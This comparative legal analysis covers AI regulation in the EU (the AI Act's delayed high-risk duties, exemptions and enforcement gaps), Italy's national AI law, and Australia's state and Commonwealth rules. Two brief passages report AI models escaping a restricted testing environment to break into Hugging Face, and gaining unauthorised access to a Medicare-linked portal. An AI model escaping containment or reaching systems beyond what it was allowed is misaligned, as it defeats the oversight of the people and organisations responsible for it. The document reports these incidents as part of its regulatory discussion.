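The Commission originally proposed to start the high-risk duties only after it had confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, made those the fixed dates instead. Fixed dates let companies plan, but they also mean the duties could start before the standards are ready. To avoid that, legislators would have to postpone the duties again, for the same reason as the first time.

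Some supporting documents also have tight deadlines. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of those monitoring duties applies. Guidance on combining the AI Act with product-safety laws is due a month earlier. The Commission has started earlier on a template for the fundamental rights assessment that some organisations must complete before deploying a system. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission will take comments on a draft until 15 January 2027, more than ten months before the assessment duty begins.

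Certification may cause more trouble. Under the recitals, bodies that already certify products such as medical devices may, subject to conditions, also assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, before the duties for AI in those products begin in August 2028. A manufacturer seeking a certificate in the spring of 2028 will need a body that a national authority has approved under the AI Act itself. If its own country's notifying authority is late, the manufacturer may have to look for an approved body in another member state.

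Legislators handled machinery more carefully. They removed it from the list of products that must meet the AI Act's full high-risk requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law. To "avoid a legal gap", these must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own requirements would have applied.

### Systems already on sale

Under Article 111 of the AI Act, the high-risk duties apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design undergoes "significant changes" from that date. The 2026 regulation clarified that the exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale or into use in the EU, so later units of the same design are also exempt.

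Suppose two companies build identical software that ranks job applicants. The first sells its tool to an employer on 15 November 2027 and the second on 15 December. Hiring is one of the listed high-risk areas, so the relevant date is 2 December 2027.

The second company must run a risk-management system, examine its training data for bias, keep technical records, design the tool for human oversight, assess its conformity with the Act and register it in an EU database. The first company owes none of this while the design stays the same, even if it sells the tool to new customers in 2028 and 2029. Its customers also avoid the duties that the Act places on employers, such as telling applicants that they are using a high-risk system. Read literally, Article 111 exempts these tools from everything in the Act except the bans, so a rejected applicant would also have no right to an explanation under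 the Act. Data-protection and discrimination law would still apply.

The postponement enlarged this exempt group. Under the original timetable, both tools would have had to meet the duties from their first day on sale. Now any hiring tool that reaches the market between August 2026 and 1 December 2027 can avoid them for as long as its design does not change significantly, so the exemption may last indefinitely.

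This gives companies a reason to release early. One sale before the deadline may be enough, if it is a lawful and genuine supply of the finished design. A company could sell an early version to a single customer in November 2027 and market it widely the following year. Nobody appears to have measured whether companies are bringing releases forward, and with a year to go it may be too soon to tell. Some may instead release late in Europe, or not at all.

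The exemption quickly loses value for frequently updated software, but the line between a minor update and a significant change is unclear. One sentence in the recitals protects a system as long as its design "remains unchanged", while under another a "significant change" ends the protection. A recital in the original Act equates significant change with "substantial modification", broadly a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. An exempt system never had such an assessment, so a regulator would have no baseline for judging later changes.

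This uncertainty may discourage improvements. If the first company finds that its tool ranks older applicants too low, it could retrain the model, but that might count as a significant change and trigger every high-risk duty at once. Leaving the fault in place would keep the exemption but risk a discrimination claim. Large employers may partly solve this by requiring compliance in their contracts, since they will not want to defend a tool that nobody has assessed.

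Only private users' high-risk systems have an open-ended exemption in the Act. *EU AI Act Member States responsibilities infographic* (Mohrs and Zenner, 2024) lists the original end dates for the other exemptions: general-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027, systems for public authorities by August 2030, and components of certain large EU databases by the end of 2030. The generators already on sale in August 2026 had four months to comply. An end date for private users' systems would have let companies sell existing stock while removing much of the reward for releasing early.

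### What the 2026 regulation centralised

The regulation also moved some supervision from the member states to the AI Office, which now has exclusive responsibility for two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model, or by another company in its corporate group. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. ChatGPT belongs to both groups, since the Commission has designated it a very large search engine (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

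Two hiring tools with the same function could therefore have different supervisors. The AI Office would supervise OpenAI if it sold a tool built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise a small software firm that built one on the same model. National authorities would also supervise employers that bought either tool, because the AI Office covers users only when they belong to the provider's corporate group. National authorities also keep responsibility for AI in some sensitive fields, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts and much of law enforcement.

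Within its area, the AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines directly. It can also charge daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force a company to cooperate. A national authority that has good reason to suspect a breach in this area may ask the AI Office to assess it, and the office then has four months to say whether it will act.

This arrangement reduces the harm from late national regulators because a single existing office now supervises the largest companies. But the office is small, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The regulation provides for "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

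In July, shortly before the office gained its new powers, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Uuk's October newsletter cites a New York Times report that it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced in this case, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, whether these affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

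### A complaint in a state with no authority

Suppose that in January 2027 a member state still has no market surveillance authority. A worker there discovers that the call centre where she works uses software to infer employees' emotions from their voices. The Act has banned this in workplaces since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The call centre has 200 staff and a yearly turnover of €20 million. It bought the software from a small German firm that built it on another company's model.

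The Act lets anyone complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, but her state has none. The AI Office cannot take the case because the firm did not develop the underlying model and the software is not part of a large platform. If the software had been the model developer's own product, she could have complained to the AI Office directly, but the office could have acted only against the developer, not her employer.

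She could write to the Bundesnetzagentur, since the ban covers selling such software for workplace use as well as using it. If the firm also sells the product in Germany, the agency could order it off the German market and seek a fine. The agency could not inspect a call centre in another country, so her complaint might stop the firm from selling the product without leading to any action against the employer that used it on her.

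Her country's data protection authority is the most promising alternative, because every member state already has one. It could order the employer to stop analysing her voice, and could fine it for using personal data unlawfully. But it would apply data protection law, under which the employer could try to justify the practice, instead of the AI Act's ban, which allows almost no justification. She could also go to court, since the ban binds her employer directly, but she would have to bring and pay for the case herself.

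All 27 member states have named authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, but these may help less than they appear to. Under the 2026 regulation, they request documents created under the AI Act through the market surveillance authority. In a state that does not yet have one, they cannot make these requests and could use only their powers under other laws.

The AI Act sets a maximum fine for a prohibited practice of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized company the lower figure applies, so the call centre could face up to €1.4 million. But the Act leaves each state to write its own penalty rules and choose who imposes them, and until her state does so, the call centre can expect no fine under the Act. If her state passed a penalty law in June 2027, it probably could not punish what the employer did before then,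 because EU law forbids retroactive penalties, but it could act if the employer kept using the software.

### Whether the Commission has taken states to court

The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a member state that breaks EU law. These proceedings start with a formal letter and can end at the Court of Justice. The Commission states on its AI Act page that it "may launch" them against a state that fails to name an authority. It does not appear to have opened any by early December 2026, sixteen months after the deadline for naming authorities.

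The Commission has acted against states in other fields. In September it sent letters over missed deadlines for several directives, including letters to 18 states about electricity rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). But it can take years to act. In July the European Commission (2026) opened a case against Finland for incorrectly writing into national law a waste directive whose deadline passed in 2020. The Commission's silence on the AI Act so far does not mean it has decided against a case.

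The Commission also has less leverage here than over directives. When a state fails to report the laws that put a directive into effect, the Commission can ask the Court for a financial penalty in the first case it brings. The AI Act is a regulation, so the Commission would normally have to win one judgment and then, if the state did not comply, return to the Court to ask for a penalty. A state could pass its law at any point in that process and pay nothing. The Commission would also have been in an awkward position during the first half of 2026, taking action against governments for a delay that it was citing as a reason to postpone the Act.

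For now the Commission relies on persuasion. At a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 November, member state representatives compared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices, according to Uuk's November newsletter. The board's next meeting is expected in early March 2027, nine months before the first high-risk duties apply.

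## Italy's national AI law alongside the EU AI Act

Besides setting up regulators for the EU AI Act, Italy passed its own general AI law, Law 132 of 2025, which took effect on 10 October 2025, before most of the Act applied. Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* (April 2026) found that only Denmark, Finland and Italy, among 19 countries surveyed, had a national AI law in place. The European Commission could object to parts of Italy's law while it was still a bill, under a procedure with no general equivalent in the United States.

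### What Law 132 adds

Italy's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) requires a parent's consent for children under 14 to use AI. Teenagers aged 14 to 17 can consent for themselves if they receive clear information. The law sets no method for checking ages. EU data protection law already lets each member state choose an age between 13 and 16 at which children can consent to online services using their data. Italy chose 14 in 2018, and its AI law goes further by requiring consent to use AI at all.

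Professionals such as lawyers and accountants must tell clients which AI systems they use, and may use AI only to support work that remains mainly their own. Employers must tell workers when they use AI, and patients have a right to know when it is used in their care. Judges must make every decision on law, facts and evidence themselves. The law also made it a crime to spread AI-faked images, video or voices without the consent of the person shown, if the fakes could pass as genuine and cause that person harm. The penalty is one to five years in prison.

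According to DLA Piper, the law was designed to add no obligations beyond the EU's, and one of its clauses provides that it creates no new obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models. That is hard to reconcile with the duties above unless rules for people who use AI do not count as rules for the AI systems. The AI Act also regulates many users, so the two laws could conflict even if that distinction holds.

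The law made the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) the general market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) the notifying authority. Financial regulators supervise AI in their own sectors, and the data protection authority covers sensitive areas such as biometrics and justice. Hermes Center, a digital rights group, had proposed a dedicated national authority in its *Addendum al policy paper sull’Autorità per l’IA* (2025).

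### The decrees left for later

Parliament gave the government twelve months, until 10 October 2026, to write the details in legislative decrees, which have the force of statute. The government has adopted two. Decree 160, on police use of AI and liability, has applied since 30 September 2026, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Decree 179 is dated 7 October, three days before the deadline, and took effect on 23 October. It sets out inspection powers, penalties and regulatory sandboxes, as Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* (2026) explains. Italy had named its main enforcer a year earlier, but its enforcement rules were not complete until almost twelve weeks after the AI Act's main stage began.

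Article 16 of the law called for further rules on the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI. The government appears to have issued no decree under that article by early December 2026. Decree 179 extends trade-secret protection to some components of AI training, but it was issued under a different article. If its power under Article 16 has expired, the government will need a new one from Parliament.

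Decree 160 also created a timing problem. It sets a prison term of one to five years for failing to adopt the safety or human-oversight measures required for high-risk AI systems, if the failure endangers life or safety. The crime has existed since September 2026, but the EU postponed the duties to adopt those measures until December 2027 at the earliest. *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), by the Italian technology company noze, reported that the government had aligned its penalties with the postponement. Prosecutors will probably have little use for this provision until the EU duties begin. A separate offence of unlawfully altering a high-risk system does not depend on those duties in the same way.

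The decree's rules on damages let an injured person obtain technical documents about an AI system. They also create a presumption that a breach of certain duties caused the harm. The Commission proposed similar rules for the whole Union in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025, so there was no competing EU text.

### How the EU checks national drafts

Directive 2015/1535 requires member states to send the Commission their draft "technical regulations" before adopting them. The term covers requirements for products and rules aimed specifically at online services, but not general laws that affect those services only incidentally. Other governments can also comment on the draft. The state cannot adopt it during a waiting period, called a standstill, that starts the day the Commission receives the draft.

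| What happens after notification | Total standstill |
|---|---|
| No formal objection | 3 months |
| Commission or another state issues a "detailed opinion" against a rule on online services | 4 months |
| Commission or another state issues a detailed opinion against a product rule | 6 months |
| Commission announces that a pending EU proposal covers the subject | 12 months |
| The Council also adopts its first-reading position during those 12 months | 18 months |

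A detailed opinion is a warning that the draft may obstruct trade within the EU. The state must report how it will respond, but once the standstill ends, it can adopt the rule anyway and risk a case before the Court of Justice.

More immediately, national courts must refuse to apply a technical regulation that the state never notified, as the Court held in *CIA Security* (1996). In *Unilever Italia v Central Food* (2000), the Court extended this to rules adopted during a standstill. Italy had notified a law on olive oil labels, and the Commission's reply that it intended to legislate on the subject triggered a twelve-month standstill. Italy adopted the law within weeks. The buyer, Central Food, then refused a delivery because its labels did not comply, and the Court held that the Italian judge had to disregard the law, even in a dispute between two private companies.

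This gives states a strong reason to notify, because a company can raise a failure to do so as a defence years later. However, the penalty applies only when a state fails to notify or to wait. A state that notifies and waits can enforce a rule the Commission opposes until a court finds that the rule conflicts with EU law.

### The Commission's objections to the Italian bill

The Italian government approved its AI bill in April 2024, a month before EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval. It notified the Commission of the bill on 2 August 2024, the day after the Act entered into force (Agrati 2025, *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*). Because the Act was no longer a proposal, the twelve-month standstill could not apply. The law firm Hogan Lovells reported that the Commission issued a detailed opinion in early November, stressing the need to align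 the bill with the Act.

Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, used a parliamentary record to identify the two provisions at issue. One would have steered public bodies towards AI suppliers that kept "critical" data in data centres on Italian territory. This would have favoured Italian data centres over those in other member states, which conflicts with the free movement of services.

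The other, Article 23, concerned labels on AI-generated content. Broadcasters and streaming services would have had to show a mark with the letters "IA", the Italian abbreviation for AI, at the start and end of any programme that AI had created or altered. Video-sharing platforms would have had to let users flag such content. The AI Act also requires disclosure of artificial content, but gives companies more choice about how they disclose it.

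Burelli gives two reasons why Article 23 conflicted with the Act. First, its stricter requirements added duties that the EU had not imposed. Second, even where the duties matched, Article 23 restated a directly binding EU rule in national law. The Court of Justice has held since the 1970s that states may not do this, because people may mistake the rule for a national one and not know that they can invoke EU law. The first argument depends on how completely the Act harmonises the subject, and Burelli cites another scholar, Inglese, who thinks the Act does not fit neatly into either full or minimum harmonisation. The second argument applies whatever the degree of harmonisation.

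The Senate deleted Article 23 in March 2025. It kept the data-centre provision but softened it, so that public bodies "may" prefer Italian locations for "strategic" data. Agrati thinks this still suggests an unjustified preference. Senators had proposed extending the preference to data centres elsewhere in the EU, which would have answered the objection more fully.

The bill also defined "AI models" more broadly than the Act defines general-purpose models, so the two laws could have covered different companies. Burelli explains that the detailed opinion did not contest this because a definition is not formally a technical regulation. The Senate nevertheless replaced the bill's definitions of AI systems and models with references to the Act. Some ambiguity remains because, as Burelli's *Commento all'art. 1* (2026) points out, the Act never defines "AI model" in general.

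### Where the AI Act allows stricter national rules

Article 2(11) is the clearest exception to the AI Act's general bar on national restrictions. It lets states keep or introduce laws, and encourage collective agreements, that are more favourable to workers when employers use AI.

Italy's rule on automated dismissals clearly fits. According to noze's description of the text approved in August 2026, an employer may not hire, dismiss or discipline someone solely by automated processing, and a dismissal decided that way is void. Suppose a delivery company's software ends a courier's employment contract because of low ratings, and no manager reviews the case. The courier can have the dismissal set aside, whether or not the software counts as high-risk under the Act. EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions, but with exceptions that an employer might try to use.

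The rule also took effect with Decree 179, more than thirteen months before the Act's corresponding duties for high-risk workplace systems, which were postponed to December 2027. Italian workers are therefore already protected, at least against fully automated dismissal. Job applicants gain much less, because the government specified that the ban does not cover searching for and selecting candidates. The government may have had little room to go further, since Article 2(11) refers to "workers" and an applicant may not count as one.

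The limit on professionals' use of AI is disputed. An accountant who let an AI system prepare most of a client's tax return could break the Italian law, although the EU AI Act does not treat that use as high-risk. Agrati argues that Italy's sector rules fit poorly with an EU law that applies across all sectors and reserves its specific duties mainly for high-risk systems. Italy can answer that it is regulating professions, which remains largely a national matter, and that the duty to inform clients concerns the professional relationship rather than the technology. That defence seems stronger for the disclosure duty than for the limit on use, which restricts AI directly. The Senate softened the limit's wording, which now describes the purpose AI must serve rather than the uses the law "permits", but kept the word "only". No court appears to have ruled on the dispute.

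### Biometric identification

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned police from using real-time biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public spaces. It allows narrow exceptions, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime, but only in member states that pass a law permitting them. The full ban applies in any state that has not passed such a law, so delay creates no gap in protection. States may also set stricter limits than the Act does.

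Decree 160 uses the Act's exceptions, and critics objected that it allows too much. The Act requires prior approval from a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority. According to noze, a public prosecutor can approve preventive use for up to fifteen days at a time, while a judge must approve use in investigations. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, which supports the government's reading that they can give this approval. But in *Prokuratuur* (2021) the Court of Justice held that an Estonian prosecutor who directed investigations was not independent enough to authorise police access to phone data, and Italy then gave that power to judges. An Italian court might apply the same reasoning to facial recognition, although preventive use comes before any prosecution.

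The decree changed after a second dispute, in which the data protection authority objected in July 2026 to a draft under which cameras would have processed the faces of everyone entering certain venues. The Act's rules on identification after the event allow targeted searches for suspects or convicted people. Studio Cataldi's *IA* reports that under the final decree, police may match faces only after a crime, and the system must delete images after seven days.

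### Checking a law before or after it passes

US states do not have to clear AI laws with the federal government before passing them. Preemption disputes usually reach a judge after a law has passed and companies have begun to prepare for it. Vermont's food labelling law changed packaging across the country before Congress displaced it. In Italy, the European Commission objected three months after Italy notified it of the draft law, and the Senate removed the labelling rule before it took effect, so broadcasters did not have to design a label they would later abandon.

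The Italian procedure was quick partly because it was narrow. It did not settle whether the law's rules on health care, courts and professions are compatible with the Act, because these were not technical regulations. Settling that will take a lawsuit or an infringement case, much as in the United States. Agrati expects Italian officials to apply the national law first in the meantime because, unlike judges, they cannot refer questions to the Court of Justice. The Commission is less neutral than a court, because it proposed the AI Act and has an interest in a broad reading of it. But its procedure has a fixed timetable and a legal basis, unlike the Trump administration's unpublished list of "onerous" state laws.

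Waiting for the EU rule leaves people without protections that a national rule would have given them sooner. The AI Act's labelling duties did not apply until August 2026, 21 months after the Commission's opinion. If Article 23 had survived and taken effect with the rest of Law 132, Italian viewers would have had labels almost ten months earlier. The Commission could reply that companies would then have had to redesign those labels for the EU rule, as food manufacturers did after Vermont's labelling law.

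The wait can be longer when the EU is still negotiating its own law. Suppose a state had notified a bill in January 2023 requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The Commission could have blocked adoption until January 2024 because the proposed AI Act covered the same subject. The state could then have enforced its law for about seven months before the Act entered into force and made it vulnerable to challenge. The EU's chatbot duty began two years later.

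States can ask to skip the standstill for urgent and unforeseeable threats to public health or safety, and, for online services, to protect children. A government that has watched a problem grow for years will struggle to call it unforeseeable. States can also act early through criminal laws that target a person's conduct rather than an online service. Italy's deepfake crime has applied since October 2025, almost fourteen months before the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

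## Australia: state AI rules and the Commonwealth's changing plans

Australian states have had no national AI statute to draft against, whereas Italy drafted its AI law alongside an EU statute. The Commonwealth proposed general rules for high-risk AI in 2024, dropped them in December 2025 and promised narrower ones in the second half of 2026. Meanwhile, New South Wales passed a law on AI at work, and several states made it a crime to create fake sexual images of real people.

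### The national position since 2024

The Australian Government's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI because the existing regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for AI's distinct risks. It offered a definition of high-risk AI and ten guardrails for developers and deployers, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Ministers could have written the guardrails into existing statutes, passed a framework law that amended those statutes, or created a single AI Act. In November 2024 a Senate committee recommended dedicated legislation for the whole economy, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*.

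The government did neither. Under its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks (IAPP, *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*). Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, called this "a major reversal". A new A$30 million AI Safety Institute would help manage specific harms. The government formally answered the Senate committee only on 1 April 2026, sixteen months after the committee's final report (Australian Government, 2026).

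Relying on existing law left part of AI regulation to the states, because work safety, most criminal law, tenancy, public hospitals and policing are mainly state subjects in Australia. If AI made a law in one of these areas inadequate, a state parliament would usually have to change it.

The national position changed again in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "Australian Standards for AI" and set up an Office of AI in his department. The standards would cover large data centres and AI training, and Parliament was expected to legislate them early in 2027 (Prime Minister of Australia, *AI in Australia's interests*). The following week, other ministers listed five safety priorities, including a "digital duty of care" for online services and AI safety at work (Fraser 2026).

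The consultation that followed in September mainly covered electricity, water and land. According to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026), the rules would apply to data centres of 30 megawatts or more and to companies training large models in Australia. Albanese said the government was not trying to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk", which could drive investment away.

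The same month, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a web portal linked to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. In October a parliamentary committee urged the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November Albanese promised mandatory safety standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and a regulator to enforce them. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare portal breach, one of which asked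 it to consider criminal penalties for the most serious failures to comply.

The November plan covers companies that the July plan would not have covered. A developer that trains its models in Texas and sells access in Australia would have to meet the new standards, even though it does no training in Australia. But the plan does not bring back the 2024 guardrails, because a bank or employer that merely uses AI is not a frontier company. The government does not appear to have published a bill by early December 2026.

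### New South Wales's law on AI at work

The New South Wales government first proposed a duty on AI at work in a workers' compensation bill of 6 August 2025, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *NSW work health and safety law update*. The duty later moved to a separate bill, which parliament passed on 12 February 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *NSW becomes first Australian state to regulate digital safety risks*) and the governor assented to on 18 February.

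The Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The 2025 version also listed software, as Mondaq's *Use of AI and automation in the workplace to be regulated* noted. Few rostering programs work without an algorithm, so dropping "software" probably changes little.

The Act adds two duties, both limited to what is "reasonably practicable". A business must ensure that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. It must also ensure this specifically when a system allocates work, and it must consider whether the allocation creates any of four risks:

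- excessive or unreasonable workloads;
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for tracking performance;
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance;
- unlawful discrimination.

The general duty changes less than it seems to, because the state's 2011 safety statute already required safe systems of work. The duty on allocating work gives inspectors and courts more definite questions to ask. According to the law firm Holding Redlich, a business cannot pass the responsibility to the algorithm's developer.

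Businesses objected most to union access. Certain union officials, known as entry permit holders, may already enter a workplace to look into a suspected breach of safety law. Under the amendment, they could also require the business to give them "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a relevant digital work system. Global Workplace Insider's *NSW Parliament passes Digital Work Systems Bill* (2026) warned that such systems may hold legally privileged documents, and that officials might use unrelated information they came across in pay negotiations. Greenwood (2026), in *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, argued for the employers' group Business NSW that information cannot be unseen.

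The concern is reasonable, because a rostering database may also hold labour costs or staffing plans. But an official who suspects that software is setting dangerous workloads can learn little by watching people work, because the targets and the rules behind them are inside the system. OHS Reps' *NSW passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026* quotes Unions NSW secretary Mark Morey calling the law a "breakthrough for hundreds of thousands of workers".

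Parliament narrowed the access power before passing it. The lower house's version, NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), set no notice period for these inspections and left the start date to the government. Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws* credits opposition parties with the changes to timing and rights. Officials must now give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice, and they cannot use the power until at least a month after SafeWork NSW, the state's safety regulator, publishes guidelines on it.

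Those guidelines have delayed the law. Only the provisions for preparing guidelines and reviewing the Act appear to have started on assent. Holding Redlich points out that the government could start the two duties without waiting for the guidelines. But according to SafeWork NSW's guide to the law, *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026*, all the remaining provisions will start after the guidelines are published. SafeWork NSW planned to consult selected groups before publishing a draft for the public. There is no sign that the duties had begun by early December, more than nine months after assent.

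The delay could also undermine the Act's required review. The minister must review the Act once the review provision has been in force for twelve months, and must report to Parliament within eighteen months of that provision starting. If it started on assent, as Holding Redlich's account implies, the review is due from 18 February 2027 and the report by 18 August 2027. The minister may then have to assess duties that have applied for only a few months, or not at all.

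### Strain on the model safety law

Australian governments agreed in 2008 to replace their differing work safety laws with one model law. Safe Work Australia, a national body, maintains the model but cannot make it law, so each parliament has to enact it and any later changes. Every jurisdiction except Victoria has enacted the model, and Victoria's 2004 statute imposes similar main duties.

The 2008 agreement lets governments add provisions that do not materially affect how the model law operates. New South Wales can justify its new duties under that rule more easily than its new inspection power. The duty to consider workloads adds detail to what the model law already requires, so a company that manages safety well in Queensland should be close to complying in New South Wales. The inspection power lets union officials demand access that they cannot demand under the model law, and a company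 needs a procedure for it only in New South Wales.

New South Wales also acted while national work on the same problem was under way. Safe Work Australia issued guidance on AI at work in July 2026, according to FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*. In October a safety review proposed new protections from AI and workplace surveillance, which the ACTU, the national union federation, welcomed in *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). If the model law covers substantially the same ground, the New South Wales minister must review the state's provisions. Under the lower house's text, the minister would consider, among other things, whether the model law gives workers a higher standard of safety. California similarly offered to accept a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, but New South Wales is required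 only to review its provisions, not to give them up.

Suppose the New South Wales provisions are all in force, and a logistics firm uses one rostering system for its warehouses in Sydney and Melbourne. The system assigns shifts and requires each worker to pick 140 items an hour. Workers at both sites begin to report back injuries and exhaustion.

In Sydney, the firm must consider whether 140 items an hour is an excessive workload or an unreasonable metric, and do what is reasonably practicable to address it. A union official who suspects a breach can give 48 hours' notice and require a manager to help inspect the system, perhaps by showing how it calculates the target.

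In Melbourne, the firm has a general duty under Victorian law to provide a safe workplace, and since December 2025 regulations have also required employers to manage psychological hazards such as excessive demands. The same target could therefore be unlawful at both sites. A union official in Melbourne could enter the workplace, watch the work and talk to staff, but no Victorian provision expressly requires the firm to help the official examine the software.

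The firm would probably lower the target at both warehouses, since it is hard to justify a pace in Melbourne that it has judged unsafe in Sydney. It would need to do more separate work to comply with the access rules because both sites share a database, and it needs a way to show an official the Sydney records without exposing Melbourne's. If Safe Work Australia changed the model law in 2028 and New South Wales followed, the firm might have to revise its Sydney procedure again, while Victoria would not have to change anything. The new text would apply to a third warehouse in Brisbane only once Queensland's parliament had enacted it.

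There is little evidence of how companies are handling this. Lander & Rogers (2026) expected a clear effect on employers that run shift or gig work, and Holding Redlich thought businesses would rely on their software suppliers to help assess risks. Neither reported what suppliers were doing.

### Deepfakes and governments' own use of AI

Victoria passed a law in 2022 against making intimate images of a person without consent, including digitally created ones, with a maximum penalty of three years in prison. The Commonwealth's deepfake offence began in September 2024 and covers sending such material over the internet or by phone, because the national Parliament has power over communications. South Australia passed an offence for degrading AI-made depictions in 2024, and New South Wales extended its intimate-image offences to AI-made material in 2025. A man who generates a fake nude image of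 a colleague and keeps it on his laptop may therefore break Victorian law but not Commonwealth law, though he may break both if he emails it.

States have also written rules for their own agencies. New South Wales has required agencies to assess AI projects under its AI Assurance Framework since March 2022. That framework was the starting point for a national framework for the assurance of AI in government, which the Commonwealth, state and territory ministers responsible for data and digital services agreed to in June 2024. Assurance means checking, with evidence, that a system works as intended and that its risks are under control. The national framework turns Australia's eight voluntary AI ethics principles, such as fairness and accountability, into practices for agencies. It also covers governance, data, risk, standards and procurement.

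This order of events avoided most of the problems seen in other cases. One state tried a method, the other governments adapted it, and no government had to displace an existing rule. It worked partly because the ministers asked for little, since the framework is not a statute, it has no common regulator, and each government decides how to apply it.

Governments have applied the agreement unevenly. The Commonwealth made its policy for agencies mandatory from September 2024, but exempted defence and the intelligence services. Queensland published its own policy and risk-assessment method that year. In 2025 the state's auditor-general found that the transport department had not fully assessed the ethical risks of cameras that use AI to detect drivers holding phones. South Australia was still consulting on its strategy for government AI in February 2026, when the technology industry group AIIA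 (2026) submitted thirteen priority recommendations. Some councils in New South Wales have referred to the state's framework in draft policies, according to GovTech Review's *Australia's National AI Plan*. No government appears to have published a comparison of how many agencies carry out the assessments, which would be the best measure of whether the agreement works.

### What a national AI law would displace

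The frontier law that Albanese announced in November would threaten few state rules, because no Australian state regulates how companies train or test frontier models. The New South Wales amendment regulates businesses that use AI at work, so a logistics firm could comply with it whatever the national regulator required of OpenAI.

A revived version of the 2024 guardrails would be different because it would put duties on employers that use high-risk AI. Section 109 of the Constitution, which makes Commonwealth law prevail over inconsistent state law, would then be very important. The outcome would depend mainly on whether Parliament intended its law to be the only one on the subject.

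| State rule | If Parliament meant its law to be exhaustive | If Parliament preserved state laws |
|---|---|---|
| NSW duty on allocating work | Would probably fall for employers under the national law | Would survive unless it directly conflicted |
| NSW union access to systems | Would probably fall if the national law had its own inspection scheme | Would survive unless the national law forbade the disclosure |
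| General state work safety duties | Would probably survive, since they are not about AI | Would survive |
| State offences of making intimate deepfakes | Would probably survive, since they concern a different subject | Would survive |
| State policies on agencies' own AI | Section 109 displaces only laws, so policies would stand until a valid national duty bound the agencies | Same |

Parliament has preserved state laws in earlier Commonwealth statutes. The Fair Work Act 2009, the national employment statute, excludes most state industrial laws for the employers it covers but expressly preserves state work safety laws. The Criminal Code likewise preserves state equivalents of its telecommunications offences, including the 2024 deepfake offence. Neither clause would automatically protect state rules from a separate AI Act, so Parliament would need to write a new clause to preserve them.

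A clause preserving state laws would not save a state rule that took away a right granted by the national law. Suppose the national law entitled any company with a federal certificate to use its rostering system throughout Australia. If SafeWork NSW then ordered a firm to stop using a certified system because its targets were unsafe, the order would conflict with that right, and the Commonwealth law would prevail. The Commonwealth Parliament could prevent this by stating that a certificate does not excuse a breach of safety law.

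Even an exhaustive Commonwealth law might not displace New South Wales's duty for every employer. If Parliament relied only on its power over corporations, the law would not cover sole traders, most partnerships or state government departments. The state duty would then no longer apply to a company that ran a warehouse, but would still apply to a partnership that ran a neighbouring one.

A gap could also open if Parliament started its exclusive scheme on the day of assent but the detailed duties later. Employers in New South Wales would immediately stop being bound by the specific duty on workloads. The general safety duty would probably still cover dangerous workloads, but union officials might lose access to the software until the national duties began.

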